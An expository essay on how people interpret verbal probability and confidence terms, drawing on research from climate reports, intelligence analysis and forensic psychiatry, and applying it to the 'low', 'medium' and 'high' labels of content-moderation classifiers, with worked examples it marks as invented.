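Asking for a single number makes a word look more precise than it is. Someone who answers "80%" for "very likely" might accept the phrase just as readily for 85%, less readily for 70% and not at all for 50%. Researchers describe this with a membership function, a curve that shows how well a word fits each probability for one person. The scale runs from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit).

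For *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners whose colored areas represented different probabilities. They asked which spinner a word described better and by how much. From these comparisons they worked out a curve for each person and word, showing how well the word fit each probability. The curves differed a lot between people but were stable for each person.

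A simpler method is to ask for the ratings directly. In this invented example, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, rate how well "very likely" fits each of these chances.

| Chance of the event | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0 |

If someone asks Ana for one number, she could reasonably give either the peak of her curve, 90%, or its balance point, 83%, without understanding the phrase any differently. The balance point is the average of the probabilities weighted by her ratings: (60 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.9 + 90 × 1 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 3, where 3 is the sum of her ratings. Ben's balance point is 75%.

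A survey that asks for a single number might therefore record Ana and Ben as 15 points apart, at 90% and 75%. Both think "very likely" fits an 80% chance well, so they would rarely argue about using it there, but they would argue about using it for a 60% chance, where Ben half accepts the phrase and Ana mostly rejects it. Single-number surveys can exaggerate disagreement in the middle of a phrase's range, and they provide little information about the edges, where people have to decide whether the phrase still applies. Budescu and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest values, which gave them a rough outline of the curve.

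### Why readings drift toward 50%

Vagueness alone could produce some of the drift. There is more room below 90% than above it, so Ana's balance point is lower than her peak, and "very unlikely" would drift upward for the same reason. If so, the drift should occur with extreme phrases on any subject, and Harris and colleagues did find it with phrases that had no climate content. It should also weaken when the text supplies a range, and it did.

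But vagueness can't explain why, in the 2014 study, about 63% of the estimates for "very likely" fell outside the IPCC's range even when the sentence stated that range. Some of these estimates may have been exactly 90%, if the researchers counted that as outside the range. A reader who sees "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 70%, however, has either missed the number or chosen not to follow it.

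Readers' own beliefs could account for some of those answers. The researchers asked what the authors meant, but people who doubt climate change may have answered with their own views instead. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between people's readings and their environmental attitudes, although those who worried more tended to give higher numbers for "very likely". In the national sample, however, Budescu, Por and Broomell found that readings varied with ideology and with views about climate change.

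Beliefs about the climate can't explain the drift in the phrases that Harris and colleagues presented alone, but a more general kind of belief might. If an expert says that some unnamed event is "very likely", a cautious reader could start from 50% and move only part of the way toward what the expert meant, and none of these experiments rules that out.

Averaging could also explain the drift. Suppose 80 out of 100 readers take "very unlikely" to mean 5%, and 20 get the phrase backwards and say 95%. The mean is 23%, though nobody gave an answer near it. The woman in Hyde Park shows that people sometimes make this mistake, and such answers may have raised the 41% mean that Mother Jones reported. A minority of reversed answers affects medians much less, but the medians in the 2009 experiment were regressive too.

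Those medians may partly reflect averaging, because the researchers averaged each person's answers across the sentences that used the same word. Three of the sentences were double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves and heavy rain were "very unlikely" not to keep becoming more frequent. A volunteer who answered 5% for two other "very unlikely" sentences but misread this one and answered 95% would average 35%, close to the actual median of 33%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, which counts against this explanation. The Hyde Park participants also read "very unlikely" regressively, and their sentences had no double negatives.

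The size of the drift also depends on which scale researchers treat as correct. A median of 86% for "very likely" is too low by the IPCC's definitions but correct by ODNI's. The medians of 67% for "likely" and 33% for "unlikely" are also correct by ODNI's definitions, and only the median for "very unlikely" would still be wrong.

Budescu also argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and extreme for ordinary usage. He and other colleagues set new cut points using the numbers that Americans attach to the words in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fit the new scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He proposed changing the ranges at an IPCC meeting in 2016. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a workshop on assessment methods, still cites the 2010 guidance.

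Vagueness and an extreme official scale probably explain most of the gap at the high end. They don't seem enough to explain the gap for "very unlikely", and confusion over negative words is a plausible additional cause. Harris and colleagues cite American research in which people disagreed most about negative phrases such as "unlikely".

### "Low" and "high" without a published range

"Low" contains no negation, and people seem to read it fairly consistently, at least in a full sentence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 301 British residents about forecasts that used one of four phrases. On average, people read "the likelihood is low" as 17.7% and "unlikely" as 18.7%. They disagreed slightly less about "the likelihood is low", with a standard deviation of 10.9 points compared with 13.3 for "unlikely". Both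 means are well within the IPCC's range for "unlikely", so the average readings were not pulled toward 50%.

The phrases still made people think about different things. When the researchers asked participants to complete a sentence saying that the likelihood of a flood was low "because…", 86% chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen. With "there is a small probability", only 43% did, although people read that phrase as a similar probability, 15.1% on average. Kent warned of something similar in 1964, when he wrote that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended.

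A classifier's "low" may not match a reader's. The average participant's figure for "low", 17.7%, would fall inside the "negligible" band of Google's Gemini filter, which extends to at least 0.229. A developer who read the filter's "low" in that everyday sense would therefore underestimate the scores of content labeled "low". The comparison is rough because a score may not be a true probability, and because people might place "low" higher if they saw "negligible" listed below it.

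"Medium" and "high" are harder to judge, because none of these experiments asked people to put a number on either label. People might read "medium" like "possibly", which Wark's analysts most often put at 50%, though they didn't all agree. Some people may use a middle word to mean an even chance and others to mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge.

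The IPCC's 2007 assessment attached numbers to "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, with "high" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Its 2010 guidance dropped the numbers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes a later IPCC summary for using these terms without numbers, since research suggests that readers will supply a wide range of their own. Most moderation labels also leave readers to supply their own numbers. Even with Microsoft's published severity grades, a reader can't tell how often "medium" content is harmful.

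Regressive reading is also harder to identify without a published range, because a researcher can't say that someone read "high" as too close to 50% without knowing what number the vendor meant. The wide differences between people apply more directly to risk labels, because they don't depend on an official scale. The poor result for the IPCC's separate table also applies more directly. It suggests that vendors would help more readers by printing cut points beside the label than by publishing them only in documentation.

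Readers who see a number beside a risk label still need to know what the number measures. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that because the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with incompatible kinds of statistics, they express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis on a normalized scale. A classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability either. A reviewer who sees "high (0.8–1)" would learn where the vendor set the cutoff, but couldn't conclude that at least 80% of comments with that label are harmful.

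A moderation team can check for Kent's problem in a few minutes. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors each write down their own judgement before a group discussion, so that they don't converge on one view. Reviewers could do the same with the question "Out of 100 comments labeled 'medium', how many do you expect to be harmful?" If the answers run from 20 to 80, the team members have agreed on a setting but expect different results from it. Unlike Kent's board, they can also find out who is closest by reviewing a sample of "medium" comments by hand and counting the harmful ones.

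## How readers mix up likelihood, severity and confidence

One reader can attach different numbers to the same word, depending on what it describes. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) recounts an experiment by Weber and Hilton in which people estimated the probability their doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. People tended to give higher numbers for the same phrase when the condition was worse.

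Severity is hard to isolate in an experiment like this because skin cancer is worse than warts but also rarer. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, concluded that people's answers depended on both how severe and how common a condition seemed. Context also had strong effects that neither factor explained. Harris and Corner (2011) reported that people also read probability words as meaning higher probabilities when environmental risks had worse outcomes.

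One proposed explanation is that readers guess higher when guessing too low would do more harm. Suppose a patient thinks a "slight chance" of cancer could mean anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally plausible. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong guess grows in proportion to the error. If guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, her best guess is 10%, the middle of the range. If guessing too low is three times as bad, because she might skip a check-up, her best guess rises to 15%, which has three quarters of the range below it. This is a sensible way to guess, but it mixes severity into an estimate of likelihood. If she then considers how bad cancer is when deciding what to do about a 15% chance, she counts the severity twice.

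Politeness is another possible explanation. Doctors often soften bad news, so a patient who expects tact may take "possible" cancer to mean probable cancer. This probably wouldn't apply to moderation labels, because few people expect tact from a classifier. The first explanation would still apply, since leaving a real threat online is harmful whether a person or a model rated it.

### Common events and rare ones

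People also read the same probability word as a higher number when the event is more common. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested this in two studies, reported in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*. In the first, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students read forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, as rated by a separate group. The base rate strongly affected how people read neutral words such as "possible" and stronger ones such as "usually".

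Readers can reasonably use background knowledge to interpret a vague word. Juanchich (2020) points out that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others 50%, so context can affect the interpretation a lot. But the forecaster may have already used the same knowledge. If a forecaster considered the month before calling snow "possible", a reader who raises the estimate because it's January counts the month twice.

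Numbers don't remove the effect entirely. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings still varied with the context. In a similar case described by Patt and Schrag, people learned the numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip and then put it into words. Those who thought the trip was to Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely", while those who thought it was to Calcutta chose stronger ones. The Calcutta group also later recalled a higher number.

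Windschitl and Weber found that such effects can arise even when people's beliefs about base rates don't explain them. An event can seem more certain just because it fits people's picture of the situation, as malaria fits many people's picture of Calcutta. A moderator might take a "low" label more seriously on a comment that looks like a typical threat, one with a name and an address, than on an oddly worded comment with the same score.

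### "Low" on an insult and "low" on a threat

None of these experiments used moderation labels, so applying their results to "low" takes some inference. Suppose a classifier rates the likelihood as "low" for two comments, a possible insult and a possible threat of violence, and each has a 15% chance of being what it appears to be. The greater harm from a threat should raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the second comment is one, but threats are also rarer than insults on most sites, which should lower that estimate.

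Severity probably affects how reviewers read "low" more than base rates do. Weber and Hilton's phrases included a low one, "slight chance", whereas Wallsten and colleagues reported a strong base-rate effect for neutral and higher words. If that is right, reviewers will overestimate how many "low" threats are real. The mistake does little harm when they are deciding which comments to read first, but it does more if they pass the estimate on to the police or to an engineer checking the classifier, because neither can tell how much of it comes from worry about the outcome.

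Reviewers may also distinguish less clearly between "low" and "high" because the labels describe something bad. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites earlier work in which people distinguished better between probability words when the words described success rather than failure. In another study, about a court case, people distinguished better between "probable" and "improbable" when the assessment was that the defendant was fit to plead rather than unfit. Every safety label describes a possible harm, so the same words might be clearer if they rated how civil a comment is.

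### Whether "low risk" means "allow"

Two phrases can describe the same odds but lead readers to act differently. A moderator told there is "a small chance" that a comment is a threat will probably want to look at it, while one told it's "unlikely" to be a threat will probably approve it. The phrases differ in what psychologists call directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening (positive) or not happening (negative).

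In a lecture, Teigen (2025) describes asking people to complete a sentence about how much it was possible to win in a lottery. About 80% wrote $1000. They then completed a sentence about how much it was "almost impossible" to win, and wrote $1000 again. Both phrases described the same outcome, but only "possible" would encourage anyone to buy a ticket.

Teigen and Brun (2003) class "probable" and "possible" as positive phrases and "not certain" and "doubtful" as negative ones, and argue that the choice between them affects people's predictions and decisions. Their earlier paper, *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), is also about this distinction. Mandel and Irwin see a particular danger for intelligence agencies, which try to stay neutral about policy, because analysts can unintentionally recommend an action through their choice of phrase.

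The word "low" seems to make people think about why something won't happen. In a British survey by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, it led most people to explain why a flood wouldn't occur. A developer will therefore probably read "low risk" as advice to allow the content, particularly since people ordinarily use "low-risk" to mean "safe enough".

Vendors' scales don't support reading "low" as permission to ignore a message. Google and Amazon both have a level below "low", and Microsoft's "low" is the mildest level of content that its filter classifies as harmful. That level includes Microsoft's example of the message from someone with thoughts of self-harm, and a support forum that ignored messages labeled "low" would leave that person without help. A label such as "mild self-harm content found" would make it clearer that someone should still read the message.

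Direction also affects whether people think a forecast was wrong. Jenkins (2018) tested 436 people with phrases that they would translate into similar numbers, and found that they judged a forecast less correct when the outcome went against the phrase's direction. The effect was smaller for low probabilities, perhaps because "small chance" can point either way. *When unlikely outcomes occur* points out that if "unlikely" means 20%, unlikely events should still happen one time in five. If a fifth of a site's "low" comments turn out to be harmful, moderators may think the classifier is broken even when it is working as intended.

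Teigen and colleagues (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found that two positive phrases about the same event raise people's combined estimate, even when each phrase suggests a low probability. On sites that run two classifiers, a moderator who sees "some chance of harassment" twice may therefore worry more than either classifier's score would justify. The extra worry can be reasonable, because two independent warnings are stronger evidence than one. But classifiers trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the second warning may add very little.

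### Low confidence in a near certainty

In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain it was a military facility. But they had found no reprocessing plant and no sign of work on a weapon, so Hayden reported a Syrian weapons program with only "low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the site because his policy required an imminent threat, and a low-confidence estimate couldn't establish one. A reader who took "low confidence" to mean "probably not a weapons program" would have misunderstood the analysts.

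Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use this case to separate probability from confidence. They also describe the opposite problem. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. Readers could have taken that to mean the chance was 90%, or that most analysts agreed it was 60%, and there was little discussion at the time of which reading was right.

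Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence has at least three meanings: how much reliable evidence an analyst has, how much reasonable people would disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more information. In moderation, a classifier may have had little Swahili to learn from, so its score for a Swahili insult rests on weak evidence. Two experienced moderators may disagree about whether a sarcastic joke is harassment. "I'm going to destroy you tomorrow" may look like a threat until someone reads the thread and finds two people arranging a chess match. A moderation team can address the first problem by testing the classifier in Swahili, the second by asking another moderator, and the third by reading the thread.

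In principle, a confidence level should change the width of the probability range a reader has in mind, but not its center. For example, "likely" might mean 65–75% with high confidence and 50–90% with low confidence, with both ranges centered on 70%. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether people read the terms this way in two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants. The first included 41 intelligence analysts.

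Experts and non-experts both mixed up probability and confidence. The confidence term changed where people placed the range more than how wide they made it. To continue the example, a reader might take "likely, low confidence" to mean 49–61%, which is barely wider than the high-confidence range but centered on 55%. Analysts write these terms for a living, so experience evidently isn't enough to prevent the mistake, although 41 analysts is a small sample.

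Many people also gave inconsistent numbers for the same probability word. Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate, a lowest value and a highest value for "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks between the questions. About a quarter of the experts and over half of the non-experts gave incoherent answers, such as a best estimate above their own highest value. If people's interpretation of "likely" can change during a survey, a moderator's interpretation of "medium" may well change during a shift.

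People who write climate reports also mix up likelihood and confidence. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked IPCC authors which range of probabilities best fit "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. The IPCC defines each term by the same range at every level of confidence.

| Phrase | Authors' ranges that fell within the IPCC's |
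|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, the authors' ranges were a few points wider, as they should be, but both ends also moved toward 50%. In earlier interviews, some IPCC authors said they considered the likelihood and confidence scales interchangeable. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

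If someone reports a 90% chance but has little evidence for it, readers can reasonably move their estimate back toward whatever seemed probable beforehand. That would shift the center of the range as well as change its width. But if the analyst has already lowered the number to allow for the weak evidence, this is a mistake, because the reader then adjusts for it a second time. A label of "likely, low confidence" on its own doesn't show whether the analyst has done this.

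People interpret confidence better when someone spells out what it means. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials three invented decisions, including whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. The text gave the probability that the hostages were there as 60% or 75%, and described in plain sentences how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed and whether further work could change their assessment. All four affected the officials' judgments. The possibility of learning more affected their willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other judgment, so they seem to have understood what that information was for.

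The experiment doesn't show that the officials fully separated probability from confidence. An official who read "little reliable evidence" and mentally lowered the 75% to 60% would also have become less willing to approve the raid, and nobody asked the officials what probability they had in mind. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three senses, giving all three the same rating only 17% of the time. Ordinary people can evidently distinguish these kinds of confidence when each has its own sentence, so much of the confusion may come from using one word for all three.

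Moderation services don't provide those sentences. They use "confidence" to mean roughly likelihood, so they have no separate term for how much to trust the score itself.

### A comment with two labels

Suppose someone posts "Somebody should pay the school board a visit tonight" under a local news story. A filter rates the comment low for likelihood of violence and high for severity. The commenter probably wants people to attend the board's meeting, but if the comment is a threat, it is a serious one.

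In this example, "low" means a 10% chance. As in Hu's formula, λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If p is the chance that a comment is a threat, publishing it has an expected loss of λ × p and removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so removing it is better when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as removing an innocent comment, the cutoff is about 2%, so the site should remove a comment with a 10% chance of being a threat. For a possible insult where both errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, so the site should publish a comment with the same 10% chance.

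A moderator could also hold the school board comment for ten minutes, before deciding whether to remove or publish it, and check whether there is a meeting that night. This would inconvenience the writer little and would probably settle the question.

Combining a likelihood label and a severity label into one loses information. Mandel and Irwin note that risk assessors often combine a scale of likelihood words with a scale of severity words in a grid called a risk matrix. A simple matrix might rate the school board comment "medium", as a compromise between its low likelihood and high severity. It might also give "medium" to an obvious but mild insult, which has high likelihood and low severity. A moderator who sees only "medium" can't tell the two apart, even though somebody needs to read the possible threat soon and a developer could safely set a fixed rule for the insult.

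Using only one of the labels causes different problems depending on which one is used. A developer who filters only on likelihood would publish the comment under most settings, while one who filters only on severity would remove it. A moderator who sees "high" and assumes it means likelihood might report an innocent parent to the police.

If the moderator sees only "low", with nothing to show what it measures, several readings are reasonable.

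| What "low" could mean | What it suggests about the comment | Action it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | It probably isn't a threat | Publish it if a miss would do little harm; otherwise have someone check it |
| Low severity | It may well be hostile, but only mildly | Publish it on a forum for adults; remove it from a children's site |
| Low confidence in the assessment | The classifier had little to go on | Have someone read it along with the rest of the thread |
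| Low priority | Other comments matter more | Leave it at the back of the queue |
| Low risk, as advice | It is safe | Publish it without reading it |

The third and fifth readings lead to opposite actions. The filter rated this comment "low" for likelihood, so the first reading is correct. The right action still depends on severity, which the one-word label leaves out.

Naming the scale would rule out some of these readings. "Violence: low severity" is hard to mistake for a statement about probability. But readers could still misread "Violence: low confidence", because Irwin and Mandel found that confidence terms changed participants' estimates of likelihood. A moderator could read it as "probably not violent" and publish the comment, even if the label meant that the classifier had almost no evidence.

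## What labels do to decisions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how developers read moderation labels, or a survey of why they choose their settings. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, notes that apps can use different score thresholds for hate speech and can handle comments that reach the threshold differently.

### What developers' code shows

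Public code shows some of these choices, but not the reasons for them. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,398 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 345,117 cases where developers had explicitly set an option for running a language model. Developers had set almost every available option at least once, but about 79% of the options appeared in at most a tenth of the projects that could have used them.

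Developers mostly set basic options, such as which model to run and how long its answers can be. Zine and colleagues put safety and moderation options in a separate category, which they don't describe as common. Their study doesn't cover Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's filters. A developer who leaves an option out of the code may be happy with the default or may not know the option exists. Either way, a developer using a recent Gemini model would end up with no filter, because its filters are off by default.

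Code-scanning tools also grade their warnings. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) found that only 13.5% of the popular projects that could use CodeQL, a tool that looks for bugs and security holes, had switched it on. Some of the others may have used a different scanner, but many maintainers probably never see a graded warning. The study doesn't cover how maintainers respond to a warning labeled "medium".

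Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment on moderation settings by recruiting developers who have set up a filter before and asking each to choose a setting for the same news site. They would tell the developers how common harmful comments are and how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Everyone would use the same classifier but with different menus. One group would see only "block high", "block medium and above" and "block low and above". A second would also see whether the labels refer to likelihood or severity, a third would see the score ranges, and a fourth would see how many comments each setting had wrongly removed or missed in a test.

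The researchers could then compare each developer's choice with the best one. The loss adds up both kinds of error, as in Hu's formula, counting each miss once, five times or 50 times. Suppose the site gets 10,000 comments, 200 of them harmful, and the classifier performs as follows.

| Setting | Misses | Benign comments removed | Loss, miss counts once | Loss, miss counts 5 times | Loss, miss counts 50 times |
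|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block high | 120 | 10 | 130 | 610 | 6,010 |
| Block medium and above | 60 | 100 | 160 | 400 | 3,100 |
| Block low and above | 20 | 800 | 820 | 900 | 1,800 |

Each setting is the best choice in one of the three cases. With these invented numbers, "medium" is best whenever a miss is as bad as 1.5 to 17.5 false alarms. A developer who always picked "medium" would therefore look like an expert in most versions of the test. The researchers would need to include some cases where "medium" is clearly wrong.

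Researchers could also give one group of developers Bedrock's naming, where "high" blocks the most, to see how many choose the opposite of what they want. They should let developers try the filter on sample comments and record who does, since someone who misreads "medium" but tests the setting may still choose well.

### Three flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's edit flags provide something close to a natural experiment on how labels affect moderators' decisions. A classifier called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. The list of recent edits can show a yellow flag for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied how moderators responded to these flags in 23 language editions.

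They compared edits that scored up to 0.03 below a cut point with edits that scored up to 0.03 above it. Edits with such similar scores should be about equally bad, so if moderators undo many more of those above the cut point, the flag is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. These are the estimates for English Wikipedia, counting edits that someone else undid within 48 hours.

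| Cut point | Share undone just below it | Share undone just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

Moderators undid almost twice as many edits just above the "likely" cut point as just below it. The colored flag may have caused this rather than the word "likely", because it draws attention to edits that moderators might otherwise have scrolled past. Wikipedia hides yellow flags by default, so at this cut point many moderators would have gone from seeing no flag to seeing an orange one.

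The "very likely" cut point is a better test of the wording, because Wikipedia shows both orange and red flags by default. The increase there was only about seven percentage points, which suggests that having a flag matters more than its wording. But moderators were already undoing nearly three quarters of these edits, so the rate had less room to rise. In some language editions, bots also undo edits above this cut point, so some of the increase may not reflect people's decisions.

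The flags also seem to have made moderators rely less on who wrote an edit. Just below the "likely" cut point, moderators undid 33.5% of edits by people without an account and 15.5% of edits by registered users. Just above it, the figures were 50.2% and 44.5%. But the flags didn't reduce every such difference. At the "maybe" cut point, the flags had a larger effect on registered users without a profile page, who are often newcomers, than on those with one.

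The extra removals don't seem to have been mostly mistakes. When moderators undid an edit by someone without an account, a third person reversed that decision 3.08% of the time just below the "likely" cut point and 2.81% just above it. This is a rough check, since people may not notice a bad removal.

Even when moderators make the final decision, developers can greatly affect it by choosing the cut points between labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe Wikipedia's cut points as arbitrary, and Wikipedia changed them over time. Each change would have altered which edits moderators looked at and undid, even if their standards stayed the same.

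### Risk labels in forensic hospitals

Forensic clinicians assess how likely offenders and psychiatric patients are to be violent, and other people use the clinicians' reports to decide how closely to supervise those assessed. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) gave 60 experienced clinicians the case histories of a higher-risk and a lower-risk patient and asked them to decide how secure a placement each patient needed. Some also received a statement of how likely the patient was to be violent again, based on an actuarial assessment, which calculates risk statistically from facts about the person.

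The clinicians distinguished best between the two patients when they had a probability statement. Without it they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide. But the study compared a probability statement with no statement, so it doesn't show that a probability works better than a label such as "high risk". The placements were also hypothetical, so nobody could check what the patients did next, and the researchers instead judged decisions by whether the riskier patient got more security.

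A summary of how the filter performs on the site's own comments is the developer's equivalent of the actuarial statement. A few alarming examples are more like a case history, and a developer who has seen only those may choose the strictest setting to be safe.

Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, tested risk words more directly, again with 60 forensic clinicians. The clinicians disagreed about what the words meant, and their descriptions of one group of violent offenders changed depending on which group they compared it with. When they already had a numerical probability, adding a word did not change their hypothetical decisions.

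A study of 60 people could easily miss a small effect, but this result suggests that a word adds little when the reader already has a number. It doesn't show what people do with a word alone, which is all that many settings menus offer. The effect of the comparison group probably matters more to moderators than to developers. After an hour of reading death threats, a moderator might consider an ordinary insult low risk, even though the classifier's threshold hasn't changed.

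The form people use to record their judgments can also change the label they choose. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and got 409 back. The respondents read summaries of patients' cases, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving the hospital, and rated each patient as low, medium or high risk. The study measured these judgments rather than decisions about what to do with a patient, but in practice someone else would act on them.

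Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more options at the low end. Those who answered in frequencies, such as "20 out of 100 patients", gave lower figures on average than those who answered in probabilities, such as "20%". But when the two groups gave the same figure, those using frequencies rated the patient as a higher risk. Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind, perhaps because people picture the 20 patients who hurt someone.

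The wording of a rating form could affect a threshold before any developer sees it. Vendors and developers often ask people to rate sample comments, then choose the threshold that best matches the ratings. If a team changed its form from percentages to "out of 100", the ratings might change, and the team could choose a different threshold for the same comments.

### "Likely" or 65%

Intelligence agencies have often avoided stating probabilities as numbers for fear that leaders would mistake a guess for a scientific finding and act on it too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern with 208 national security officials at the National War College and 1,458 people recruited online. Everyone read about three invented decisions: whether to attempt a hostage rescue, whether to launch a drone strike, and whether to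 help local forces fight insurgents.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the chances either as words from ODNI's scale or as percentages near the middle of each word's range, such as 65% for "likely". Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

The numbers made people more cautious, the opposite of what the agencies feared. In the online group, average support for acting fell by 0.45 points. The researchers also gave a hostage scenario with middling odds to another 199 officials. Their average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

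The results for the 208 officials were weaker. Their support for acting fell by 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points in the hostage scenario with middling odds. The evidence of an effect on officials is fairly convincing for that scenario, but the effect may not apply to security decisions in general.

One possible reason is that "65%" makes it easy to notice the 35% chance of being wrong, while "likely" sounds like encouragement. Confusion is a less plausible reason, because people who saw numbers were no less confident in their choices. The experiment shows that the same odds led to different choices, but it can't show which group decided better, because none of the scenarios had a correct answer.

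A moderation filter has no clearly cautious setting, since blocking a comment can wrong its writer and publishing it can hurt its readers. A developer who saw "65% likely to be harmful" might hesitate to block such comments automatically. It would be good if the developer used the delay to test the filter, because a day's delay does little harm compared with months of using the wrong setting.

Numbers caused more problems when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues found that people were more overconfident when they gave estimates in numbers than in words, especially if they were bad at estimating. Training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that two minutes of it significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. A developer who guesses that 90% of "medium" comments are harmful could be overconfident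 too, and would do better to count how many actually are.

### Betting on words

Laboratory studies of gambling have found much smaller differences between words and numbers. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a 1988 study by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten in which people bid for lotteries. The chance of winning or losing appeared as a number, a picture or a phrase that the bidder had supplied earlier. With numbers, people won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less, but their bids were almost the same in all three formats.

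The bidders were reading their own words, an advantage developers don't have. In 1990 Budescu and Wallsten removed that advantage by having people work in pairs. One person saw a spinner and described its odds to a partner, who then bid. The average bids and expected winnings were the same whether the first person used words or numbers. In another study from that year, sports journalists forecast events in basketball games and students ranked bets using only those forecasts. The students did equally well with words and numbers.

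Wallsten and Budescu report one exception, a 1994 study in which words worked as well as numbers when there were two possible outcomes, but worse when there were four. People in the study used someone else's forecast to estimate how many times out of 100 an event would happen. A comment that could be harassment, hate speech, a threat or harmless may therefore be harder to describe in words than one that is either harmful or not, though nobody has tested this.

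These results are puzzling, given how much people disagree about the meaning of probability words. The review's explanation is that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". To place a bid, people must choose one value. In the reviewers' model, they discard the probabilities that fit the word poorly and pick from the rest, with better-fitting values more likely to be picked.

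For example, suppose Ana, the invented reviewer who rated how well "very likely" fits different chances, considers only the chances she rated at 0.5 or more. These are 70% (rated 0.5), 80% (rated 0.9) and 90% (rated 1). If she picks among them in proportion to her ratings, she'll act on 70% about 21% of the time, 80% about 37% of the time and 90% about 42% of the time. Her average is 82%, so if the writer meant about 80%, her errors will mostly cancel out over hundreds of bets.

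A developer's varying readings of a label won't cancel out, because she chooses a threshold only once and may happen to read "very likely" as 70% that day. According to the review, decisions varied somewhat more with words than with numbers, though the decisions were about equally good on average. A thousand developers could likewise choose well on average while many set thresholds that were too strict or too loose for their sites. The finding that words did no worse is therefore more reassuring for moderators, who make many small decisions, than for developers.

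Describing chances in words instead of numbers also changed what people paid attention to. In a 1994 study, González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten asked people to rank sets of bets in which larger prizes had lower chances of winning. People's rankings followed the size of the prizes when the chances were given in words, and followed the chances when they were given in numbers. People did equally well overall with either format because the prize was the better guide in half of the sets and the chance in the other half.

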